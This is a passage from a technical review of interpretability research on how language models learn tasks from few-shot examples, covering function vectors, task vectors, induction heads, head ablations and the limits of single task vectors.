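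## How examples form the vector and how later layers use it

Todd and colleagues built each function vector from 100 prompts, so their vectors don't show what a single prompt contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector v(p) from each prompt p by summing the outputs of the FV heads at its last token. They measured a vector's quality by adding it to prompts that contained only a query, at a range of layers and strengths, and recording the best accuracy. They used six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion weights, and prompts with three, five or ten demonstrations.

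### Separating the demonstrations

To isolate one demonstration's contribution, Wang and colleagues masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that demonstration and the query. The FV heads then produced a partial vector vᵢ. If contributions simply add, the vector from the full prompt should be close to a weighted sum of the partial ones:

v(p) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

They fitted one weight for each position in the prompt and required the same weights to work for a whole batch of prompts.

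Attention makes some of this additivity automatic. Suppose a head gives two demonstrations scores of 2 and 0, which softmax converts to shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If a mask hides one demonstration, the other gets the whole share, so the head outputs v₁ or v₂ alone. The unmasked output, 0.88v₁ + 0.12v₂, is a weighted sum of these two outputs. But the shares vary across prompts and heads, and the mask can also change the last token's query vector and therefore the scores. A single set of weights could therefore fit badly.

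The reconstruction fitted well in Gemma 2 2B, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the real and reconstructed vectors. Wang and colleagues compared this with two controls. Partial vectors taken from other prompts for the same task often still gave a cosine of 0.80 to 0.85, while partial vectors with scrambled directions gave almost zero. Much of the fit therefore comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share, which almost any weighted sum of partial vectors would reproduce. The evidence that a prompt's particular demonstrations add up to its vector is the smaller rise from about 0.8 to above 0.9.

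When added to new prompts, the reconstructed vectors also recovered most of the accuracy that the real ones produced. In a preliminary test with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, they reached 82% to 112% of that accuracy. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a similar form for task vectors, a linear combination of the demonstrations.

Like the function vector, the weight change from one gradient step is a sum with one term per demonstration and no term for the query, so additivity doesn't favour function vectors over gradient descent. The two accounts are easier to tell apart by how the demonstrations affect one another.

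### How demonstrations change each other's weight

Tokens in later demonstrations can attend to earlier ones before the FV heads read any of them. Wang and colleagues take the name for this, contextualisation, from earlier work by Bakalova and colleagues. To measure its effect, they cut all attention between demonstrations, and between the demonstrations and the query, while leaving the last token free to attend to everything. The fitted weights in Gemma 2 2B for prompts with five demonstrations were:

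| Task | Attention between demonstrations | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | Cut | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capital cities | Intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, partly ambiguous | Cut | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, partly ambiguous | Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

For capital cities, later isolated demonstrations get more weight, and contextualisation removes this bias. In the past-tense prompts, some demonstrations are ambiguous. For example, "let → let" fits both the past tense and copying, while "make → made" rules out copying. Contextualisation raises the combined weight of the two unambiguous demonstrations, the second and fourth, from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the last demonstration's weight falls to almost zero.

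Attention shifts in the same way. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the FV heads' attention to demonstrations without contextualisation and 61% with it. Wang and colleagues argue that unambiguous demonstrations attract attention even in isolation, and in shorter prompts they found that swapping the keys of ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations removed the preference. But three demonstrations out of ten would get 30% by chance, so in the longer prompts most of the preference depends on contextualisation.

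They conclude that the heads attend more to demonstrations that reveal the task. A simpler preference for demonstrations whose answer differs from the input would explain part of the result, because in four of their five ambiguous tasks the ambiguous demonstrations repeat the input. The exception is English-to-Japanese translation, where the ambiguous answers are words that would also be correct in Chinese, such as 大学 for "university". Contextualisation had much less effect on that task. On a scale where 1 means equal attention to all ten demonstrations, it lowered the score from 0.992 to 0.976, compared with a fall from 0.983 to 0.881 for the past-tense task.

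Contextualisation could improve the vector by changing where the last token attends, through queries and keys, or what it collects there, through values. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues combined queries and keys from one run with values from another. Let F(a, b) be the vector's accuracy, where a is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact run and 0 if they come from the cut one, and b does the same for the values. The credit due to queries and keys is their average effect over the two settings of the values:

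φ = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Suppose accuracy is 40% when neither the queries and keys nor the values are intact, 60% when only the queries and keys are, 45% when only the values are, and 70% when both are. Intact queries and keys add 20 points without intact values and 25 points with them, so their contribution is the average, 22.5 points of the 30-point gain. Values contribute the other 7.5. On ambiguous prompts, queries and keys contributed at least five points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt layout, and values did so in 56. On ordinary prompts, both contributed less than five points in 48 of 90 combinations.

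This is some evidence against plain gradient descent as a description of these heads. In von Oswald and colleagues' stacked layers, including the GD++ version, labels affect attention only through the values. Whether "let → let" is ambiguous depends on its label, yet that ambiguity affects the function vector mainly through queries and keys. Wang and colleagues also point out that the one-layer constructions weight a demonstration by how similar its input is to the query, while FV heads give more weight to demonstrations that identify the task.

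They also prove that this second kind of weighting can arise in a simple model, with one softmax head between two MLPs, that must identify which of two tasks a prompt demonstrates. At the optimum, every unambiguous demonstration of a task produces the same vector, and ambiguous demonstrations receive less attention whenever a prompt contains both kinds. The proof assumes single-token demonstrations and a penalty on large vectors and abrupt changes in the output. It explains why the pattern is useful but does not show that language models learn it for that reason.

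The last token's query vector seems to need only rough information about the task. In an exploratory test, Wang and colleagues computed it from prompts whose demonstrations repeated the input, repeated the answer or reversed the task. In many cases these query vectors worked about as well as those from correct prompts, so most of the information about the exact task may come from the demonstrations' value vectors.

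### Adding more demonstrations

If each demonstration adds to a weighted average, new demonstrations should change the function vector less and less. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, extracted function vectors from LLaMA 2 7B with 4 to 10 demonstrations and compared the vectors from consecutive counts, such as 4 and 5. The cosine similarity approached 1 as the number of demonstrations grew, and certain heads had a large causal effect at every prompt length. The researchers conclude that the model forms a consistent representation of the task.

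Similarity between neighbouring vectors is weak evidence for that. If each extra demonstration turned the vector by 5 degrees in the same direction, neighbouring vectors would have a cosine of 0.996, but the vectors for four and ten demonstrations would be 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87. The additive picture also predicts that neighbouring vectors become more alike regardless of how good they are, because adding a tenth item to an average shifts it less than adding a fifth.

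More usefully, Chung and colleagues compared accuracy with how close each prompt's own vector was to the average function vector. On a news dataset and an emotion dataset, prompts that the model answered wrongly tended to have vectors further from the average. On three multiple-choice datasets, the vectors were all about equally close to the average, possibly because every such prompt has the same format.

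Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length. A vector can point in the right direction and still be too weak to affect the answer, so the effect of extra demonstrations also depends on the layers that use the vector.

### From the vector to the answer

Tracing the later layers is easier when the task is simple. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses patterns of three random words, so the words' meanings don't help predict the answer. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, as in "dog, sun, dog". Under ABB it repeats the second, as in "dog, sun, sun". If the prompt ends with "cup, hat", the answer is "cup" under ABA and "hat" under ABB.

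Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had found three groups of heads that solve such problems in Llama 3 70B:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert words into variables according to how the words relate. The final "dog" in "dog, sun, dog" becomes an A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. At the end of an ABA prompt, they predict another A.
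3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that A stands for in the query and predict "cup".

Symbolic induction heads thus do with variables what ordinary induction heads do with tokens.

Wessel uses pairs of prompts to separate heads that carry the rule from heads that carry the answer. An ABA prompt ending in "cup, hat" and an ABB prompt ending in "hat, cup" both have the answer "cup". Wessel copies a head's output from the first prompt to the second. If this pushes the prediction towards "hat", the head must carry the rule, because ABA applied to "hat, cup" gives "hat", which was not the answer to either prompt. To find retrieval heads, Wessel keeps the rule fixed and swaps the two query words.

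In Gemma 2 2B, most of the leading heads were the same with one demonstration as with ten, but the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold and accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 99%. Wessel copied the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from prompts with ten demonstrations into prompts that contained only the query. This raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 8% to 73% on ABB. The query was the same for both rules, so the copied outputs determined which word the model repeated. Later layers can evidently use the rule even if the prompt contains no demonstrations.

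The rule information is largely independent of the words. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying from a prompt with entirely different words worked as well as copying from a matched prompt. On ABA in Gemma, copying from a prompt with entirely different words kept 73% of the effect.

For the function-vector test, Wessel added up the average outputs of 29 heads from across the circuit, making one vector per rule, and added it to query-only prompts at layer 12 of Gemma's 26. Wessel then ablated one group of heads at a time by setting its output to zero:

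| Condition | Accuracy on ABA (%) | Accuracy on ABB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 1 | 11 |
| Function vector added | 86 | 89 |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65 | 89 |
| Vector added, retrieval heads ablated | 13 | 29 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0 | 0.5 |

The vector is an average over prompts with different words, so it contains the rule but not a specific word like "cup". The later retrieval heads are therefore essential for fetching "cup" from the query. The symbolic induction heads normally supply the rule, so the vector can replace them. It does so fully on ABB and partly on ABA.

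These results required scaling the vector to 25 times its natural size. Accuracy on ABA rose to only 2% with the vector at its natural size, 55% at ten times that size, and 22% at 100 times. A random vector of the same length had no such effect, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But the experiment shows what the later heads can do with an unusually strong signal, which may differ from what they do in an ordinary forward pass.

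### Why the two rules differ

Wessel reports the difference between ABA and ABB but doesn't explain it. One likely reason is that ABB is easier for Gemma. Without demonstrations, the model repeats the second word 11% of the time and the first 1%. After one demonstration, accuracy is 57% on ABB and 17% on ABA. The ABB vector only has to strengthen an existing tendency, while the ABA vector has to overcome it and may depend on the symbolic induction heads to do so. The strongest of these heads are in layers 12 to 17, where they can respond to the added vector and reinforce it.

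Alternatively, the symbolic induction heads may also carry information about the particular words, which a vector averaged over many prompts would lose. Copying only these heads from a prompt with different words kept about 73% of the gain on ABA and 85% on ABB, so ABA seems to depend somewhat more on this information. Running the ablation in Llama 3.1 8B would help decide between the two explanations, because both rules have a low baseline there (2.5% for ABA and 1% for ABB without demonstrations). Wessel tested function vectors only in Gemma.

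The retrieval heads can't fully explain a task like antonyms, because the answer "late", unlike "cup", isn't in the prompt. The model has to get it from its weights. Wessel also examined letter patterns such as "a b c, a b d", where the answer can contain a new letter. The leading symbolic induction head and leading retrieval head were the same as before, but Wessel did not add function vectors to these prompts.

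Other models may also divide the work differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind developed symbol abstraction heads too, but in those models the heads inferred the rule and a rotation mechanism applied it to the query.

### How training produces task vectors

Small models trained from scratch show when a task vector develops. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, divide ICL into encoding, which represents the task in the activations, and decoding, which uses that representation to answer. This resembles Hendel and colleagues' split between learning and application, but Han and colleagues ask how training creates the two parts.

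They trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs, of which only four affected the answer. Each prompt used one of four possible groups of four inputs, with new weights. A model that ignores the groups needs up to 16 demonstrations to determine the rule, while one that recognises the group needs about four.

Early in training, the model represented all four groups alike and behaved like a sparse regression over all 16 inputs. Then one group separated from the rest in the activations, and the model began to solve that group's problems as four-input regressions. Later the other three groups separated from one another, and performance on them improved in the same way. Encoding and decoding developed together, as expected, since each is of little use without the other.

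Patching confirmed that the model used these representations. Halfway through this process, Han and colleagues replaced the activations after layer 5 with another group's average activations. The error rose sharply when the model represented the two groups separately, but not when it still represented them alike. At the end of training, patching in any wrong group's average raised the error, while patching in the right group's average lowered it.

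This model identifies a known group and also fits weights it was not trained on. The average for a group has no information about the weights in the current prompt, so the model must get those another way. A task vector could therefore select a procedure, and that procedure could in principle be gradient descent. Han and colleagues infer the type of regression from the model's errors, but this doesn't show whether the model takes gradient steps.

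Separate task vectors did not form when one procedure could solve several tasks. Han and colleagues trained another transformer on linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU (linear with a bend at zero) and quadratic regression. It learned the first three, but their representations overlapped heavily, and removing heads one at a time showed that the three tasks relied on many of the same heads. A model has little need to distinguish tasks that it solves in the same way. This may be why studies of linear regression describe an algorithm while studies of word tasks describe a vector.

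In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for task vectors in a three-layer transformer trained on ordinary linear regression with six inputs. They saved the activation at a label and inserted it at a placeholder token before a new query, in a prompt with no demonstrations. The average squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The rules came from six loose clusters, but knowing only the right cluster would have left most of the guessing error. The vector therefore probably carried much of the rule itself, so a task vector can in principle hold a rule the model has never seen.

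However, the vector appeared only when each label directly followed its input. When an extra token separated them, as the arrow does in Hendel and colleagues' format, Yang, Lin and colleagues found no sign of a vector. They suggest that language models summarise the task at the arrow because of its meaning, which a model trained on numbers would not have learned.

The vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers and harder to find in deeper ones, possibly because a deeper model can solve the regression directly. They were also clearest around the point where extra demonstrations stopped reducing the error, and tended to spread out after that. In LLaMA 2 7B, by contrast, Chung and colleagues found vectors that became more alike as demonstrations were added, though only up to ten and on different kinds of tasks.

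Standard training evidently allows a transformer to put the whole task into one vector but does not require it to. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained for this by adding a second loss that measured how well the model answered from the vector alone. Accuracy from the vector then became comparable to accuracy with many demonstrations, and ordinary ICL performance stayed about the same.

### What remains untraced

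Wang and colleagues' interventions cover the partial vectors from the demonstrations, their changing weights and their approximate sum, which are the middle steps between demonstrations and answer. None of these studies traces the earlier step, in which the tokens of "hot → cold" produce a partial vector for "opposite", so gradient descent could still play a part there.

How later layers use the FV heads' output is clear only when the answer is a word to copy from the query. On the antonym task, no one has identified the heads or MLPs that combine "opposite" with "early" to produce "late". It is also unclear which features of ordinary text lead a language model to develop FV heads, because the small models were trained on sequences that already looked like few-shot prompts.

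## Which attention heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Adding a function vector to a prompt can make a model do a task, but the model might do the task another way when given ordinary demonstrations. Ablation can show which heads it normally relies on. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) ablated induction heads and FV heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The models are now old: four versions of GPT-2 from 2019, and seven Pythia models and Llama 2 7B from 2023.

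### Two scores for every head

For the induction score, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. If r′ᵢ is the second copy of token rᵢ, the score of head a is

S(a) = (1/50) Σᵢ (attention of a from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁)

averaged over 1,000 such sequences. A perfect induction head scores 1. The FV score is Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score, which is about 20 heads each in a model with 1,024. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and shared 5–15% in the rest. FV heads tended to lie slightly deeper than induction heads. But the scores are related, since in most models the typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score. FV heads overlap much more with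 symbolic induction heads, for which Wessel cites a correlation of 0.82.

### Removing one group and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt removed a head by replacing its output with the average of that output over their tasks. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and tested each model on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. They had not used any of these 19 tasks to compute the FV scores.

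Removing FV heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. As the researchers removed more heads, the drops from removing FV heads and induction heads became more similar. By then the two groups shared many heads, so they repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of FV heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

With the exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing either group had similar effects, and the difference between them grew with model size.

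The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because the FV score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures where a head attends in random text. Heads chosen for their effect on answers should do well in a test of that effect, even on new tasks. The result for induction heads is therefore more informative. Backup heads might hide part of the induction heads' contribution, but this becomes less plausible when a fifth of all heads are removed.

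FV scores also don't reliably show how much a model depends on its FV heads. The scores showed no clear trend with model size, and they were very low in Llama 2 7B, but removing that model's FV heads still lowered its few-shot accuracy. In Pythia 2.8B, adding the function vector to shuffled prompts did not restore most of the lost accuracy, yet the model depended on its FV heads as the others did. A group of heads can evidently be necessary for few-shot accuracy even if adding the sum of their average outputs is not enough to restore it.

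### Why the two measures of ICL disagree

Olsson and colleagues based their case for induction heads on a broader measure of ICL, the fall in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing FV heads did, the reverse of the ranking for few-shot accuracy, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either group had no more effect than removing random heads.

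Subtracting the late-token loss from the early-token loss explains much of the reversal. Suppose a model's loss is 3.2 at the 50th token and 2.7 at the 500th, a difference of 0.5. An ablation that adds 0.3 to both losses makes the model worse at both positions but leaves the difference at 0.5. An ablation that adds only 0.1 to the early loss and 0.3 to the late loss cuts the difference to 0.3.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage at each position in models with 3 billion weights and found roughly these two patterns. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing FV heads largely levelled off after the early part of the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the paper's conventional model, FV heads mattered more than induction heads for predicting late tokens too, yet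 induction heads still appeared more important when measured by the token-loss difference.

The two shapes probably differ because a long text contains more names and phrases to copy, while its first 50 tokens may already show what kind of text it is. A prompt with ten word pairs can be under 100 tokens, so most of what a model learns from it may come too early for the token-loss difference to measure.

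Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference can move in opposite directions. As Kapl and colleagues trained their models, few-shot performance rose but the token-loss difference fell, because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of late ones. Few-shot accuracy is the relevant measure for studying how a model learns a task from demonstrations, and evidence from the token-loss difference deserves little weight there.

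### From induction head to FV head

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training in the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose, but no head changed from an FV head into an induction head.

Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads did. Few-shot learning may therefore depend on induction heads early in training but not later. Removing heads at the intermediate checkpoints would test this.

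Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about the change. They favour the first, in which learning to copy by induction helps a head develop the more effective FV mechanism, and the head then stops copying. In the second, FV heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They argue against the second on the grounds that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still hurts accuracy.

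The choice of cutoff weakens that argument. It excludes only the top 2% of induction heads, and the typical FV head falls just below that, at the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores. Many of the supposedly pure FV heads could therefore still be doing some induction. The first conjecture also has a gap, since some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training.

### Models that reuse their layers

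Dependence on induction heads also varies with how a model gets its depth. Kapl and colleagues compared three models that each apply 36 layers to a prompt:

| Model | How it reaches 36 layers |
|---|---|
| Conventional | Trains 36 separate layers from the start |
| Grown | Starts with 4 layers and repeatedly copies the middle four; the copies then train separately |
| Looped | Has 28 separate layers and applies a block of eight of them twice |

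The conventional, grown and looped models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on 19 few-shot tasks, with the same exclusion. FV heads again mattered more than induction heads in every model. But removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the conventional one, in both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference.

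In the grown model, copying layers also copies induction heads. Its 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of them descend from two that were already strong before the first copying. FV heads form later, so fewer are available to copy at that stage. Copying can't explain why the looped model depends more on its induction heads than the conventional model does, even though the two models ended up with similar induction scores.

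Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Their models are much newer than Yin and Steinhardt's but no larger than the largest of those, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trend with scale continues in larger models.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing short random sequences, each repeated once, into the ordinary training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion weights. This made induction heads more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Among the models with 1 billion weights, the one trained only on ordinary text did best on tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection.

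Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt ICL more than removing random heads did, and it hurt the models trained on ordinary text most. Extra training on copying seems to have spread induction over more heads without making the models depend on it. Induction heads also tend to have high FV scores, so part of the harm may come from losing FV heads.

### Tasks that need other heads

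Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, give induction heads a much larger role. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, removing even a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, it lowered few-shot performance to nearly the level without demonstrations.

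Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. That is plausible for the language tasks, but neither of these two models is among the 12 they studied. Abstract pattern tasks are also the kind that copying can solve, so induction heads may matter there even if they don't also act as function vector heads.

Some tasks depend on heads in neither group. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies addition in which every demonstrated answer is one too high, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5". With 16 demonstrations, the model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. With six heads removed, it gave the ordinary sum every time. These heads resemble induction heads in structure, but each contributes part of the function "add one" instead of a token to copy. None is an FV head. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation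 Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that Llama-3-8B-instruct relies on only a few heads for a family of tasks that add a fixed number to the input.

Translation depends on both FV heads and concept induction heads, for different reasons. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word instead of its exact tokens. Removing either group lowers accuracy by a similar amount, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish their roles, but patching does. Patching in activations from another prompt's FV heads can change the language of the answer, while patching in activations from its concept induction heads can change the meaning.

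Removing a head can also lower accuracy indirectly, by impairing other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies heads whose activations show which hidden set of transition rules produced a sequence. Removing them sharply lowered the accuracy of the model's predictions, but it also made the induction heads worse at finding the right tokens. Removing FV heads may likewise lower accuracy partly by impairing later heads that use their output.

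### Heads that oppose the right answer

Some heads make the right answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion weights on two families of rules. Each prompt gives four labeled pairs of numbers, such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B", and asks for the label of a fifth pair. In the hierarchical family, the label depends on a comparison, such as whether the sum is above 7. In the modular family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

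Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the two labels' scores depends on the demonstrations. The next step was to keep the query fixed, change the demonstrated rule, and restore one head's direct contribution. The head's effect is

d = (change from restoring the head) / (change from restoring the whole prompt)

averaged over pairs of prompts. If the correct rule raises the log-probability of the right label, relative to the wrong one, by 2, and restoring one head raises it by 0.2, then d is 0.1. Wang calls heads with d of at least 0.05 writers and heads with d of −0.05 or less cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

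Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy on 500 new prompts in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 points:

| Rules and model | Intact (%) | Writers set to zero (%) | Cancellers set to zero (%) | Both set to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 57.6 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
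| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 50.4 |

Opposing effects can hide each other. In the 410M model on hierarchical rules, removing the writer heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the canceller heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so an experimenter who tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads don't matter.

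The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the models could barely do the tasks. If all rules and number pairs are equally likely, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on the hierarchical rules and 71% on the modular ones. No model started above these scores, so some of the improvement could come from giving the common label more often. Replacing the writers with their average outputs also raised accuracy on the modular rules, by 4 to 9 points, which is hard to explain if writers simply help.

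The prompts can also be ambiguous. The four labelled pairs above, which are Wang's own example, fit both the rule "the sum is above 7" and another rule in the same family, "the second number is above 3". The two rules give different labels for the query "6,3", so a head that supports the second rule would count as a canceller even though that rule also fits the demonstrations.

In 20 of the 27 cases, the cancellers' effect came mainly from the content of the prompt (the demonstrations and the query) rather than from its punctuation or its start. Their role also changes with the task. Removing the hierarchical cancellers from the 410M model made correct antonyms less likely, so these heads help on the antonym task.

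It is unclear how many of these heads are function vector (FV) heads in the usual sense, because Wang did not compare them with the heads that Todd and colleagues' method selects. That method keeps the heads that do most to restore the right answer, so it would tend to leave out cancellers.

An opposing head is not necessarily a defect, because the softmax regression models of He and colleagues also needed a negative group of heads to approximate a gradient step.

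### Gradient steps also run through attention heads

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are evidence against the idea that literal copying drives few-shot learning in models with more than a billion parameters, at least on word tasks. They don't rule out Olsson and colleagues' looser version of induction, because the induction score measures only exact repetition.

The ablation results have less bearing on the implicit gradient descent account. A gradient-like computation would also have to run through attention heads, so removing the heads that carry it out would destroy it. Ablation can show that accuracy depends on a few heads, but not what those heads compute.

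The way researchers choose FV heads gives a small clue about whether these heads perform gradient descent. A head gets a high FV score only if its output remains useful after averaging over many queries. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the head's output at the query is proportional to the query. In the earlier example with the rule y = 2x, one step predicts 3 for the query 3 and −3 for the query −3, which average to zero. Such a head would get a low FV score, so FV heads are probably not taking this step at the last token. Gradient-like steps at the demonstration tokens could still produce the information that FV heads collect, and removing the FV heads would then reduce few-shot accuracy just as much.

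Ablation could test the gradient account more directly if it predicted how much damage to expect. In the regression example where every layer halves the remaining error, skipping one of eight layers would double the final error but leave most of the learning intact. If a few heads write the whole task at once, removing them should do far more damage. Looped models would suit this test because they apply the same weights more than once. Kapl and colleagues removed heads from each pass separately, but compared groups of heads and did not look for gradient steps.

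## What a single task vector fails to carry

On some few-shot tasks, function vectors and task vectors recover little of the performance gained from demonstrations. The extraction method may have missed a vector that would work. But if the task needs more than any single vector can hold, the failure is evidence against the idea that a model compresses its demonstrations into one vector.

### A vector that acts like one demonstration

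Dong, Jiang and colleagues make the most precise argument that a single task vector is inherently limited. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, they conjecture that a task vector inserted into a new prompt works like a single demonstration blended from the original ones.

The conjecture comes from their analysis of linear-attention transformers on regression problems y = Wx, where y is a vector too. Each demonstration takes up three tokens: the input, a blank token in place of the arrow, and the label. Within a restricted family of weights, they look for settings at which the gradient of the loss vanishes. They find settings where the first layer joins each input to its label and later layers carry out GD++, the variant of gradient descent described earlier. The first layer also writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations onto each arrow, apart from scale factors:

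(x̃, ỹ) = (Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ)

Because the rule is linear, a blend of correct examples also fits it. For example, averaging (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives (1.5, 3), another correct example of y = 2x.

A zero gradient at this structure doesn't guarantee that training ends there, but the trained weights closely matched it. When Dong and colleagues moved the vector from the last arrow into a prompt with only a query, the model did about as well as with one ordinary demonstration.

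Their explanation of why the blends form is more speculative. Models trained with arrow tokens did no better than models trained without them. The blends lower the loss only if training randomly deletes tokens, when they serve as spare copies of lost demonstrations. Language model training often doesn't delete tokens, but the researchers suggest position codes and normalisation might have a similar effect.

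### Swapping two letters

One gradient step from zero on a single demonstration (x̃, ỹ) gives a weight matrix proportional to ỹx̃ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so it maps every query to a multiple of ỹ.

Suppose the task is to swap the case of a letter, with "a" as the vector (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). The two demonstrations, a → A and A → a, contribute one outer product each:

[0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

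The sum swaps the two letters correctly. But if the model first averages the demonstrations, x̃ and ỹ are both (½, ½), and the outer product is [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]. Both letters then produce (¼, ¼), which points halfway between "a" and "A". Other weights don't help, because the outputs for the two letters still lie on one line, while the correct answers are at right angles.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can send x to y and y back to x only if y equals x or −x. Both outputs lie on one line through the origin, so y must be some multiple c of x. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must give x, so c is 1 or −1.

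They tested this prediction in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Their mixed tasks combine a mapping with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", so the model has to work out the direction from the query. Some of the accuracies were:

| Task | One direction: prompt | One direction: task vector | Reverse: prompt | Reverse: task vector | Mixed: prompt | Mixed: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
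| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The letter task gives the cleanest result because the ordinary prompt made no mistakes on it. The task vector could still produce the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. On French and the past tense, the ordinary prompt also performed poorly on the mixed task, so part of the vector's drop there may be because that task is harder.

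Task vectors scored closer to ordinary prompts on two other tasks, with 0.98 versus 1.00 on copying letters and 0.73 versus 0.83 on antonyms. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions in their theorem, y = x for copying and y = −x for antonyms.

The theory explains less than this match suggests. The theorem covers one pair of vectors, but copying an alphabet involves many. A rank-one matrix can't copy even two letters whose vectors point in different directions, because all its outputs lie on one line. It also couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, which the task vector did 91% of the time. Llama-7B must get most of each mapping from its own weights, with the vector only selecting which mapping to use.

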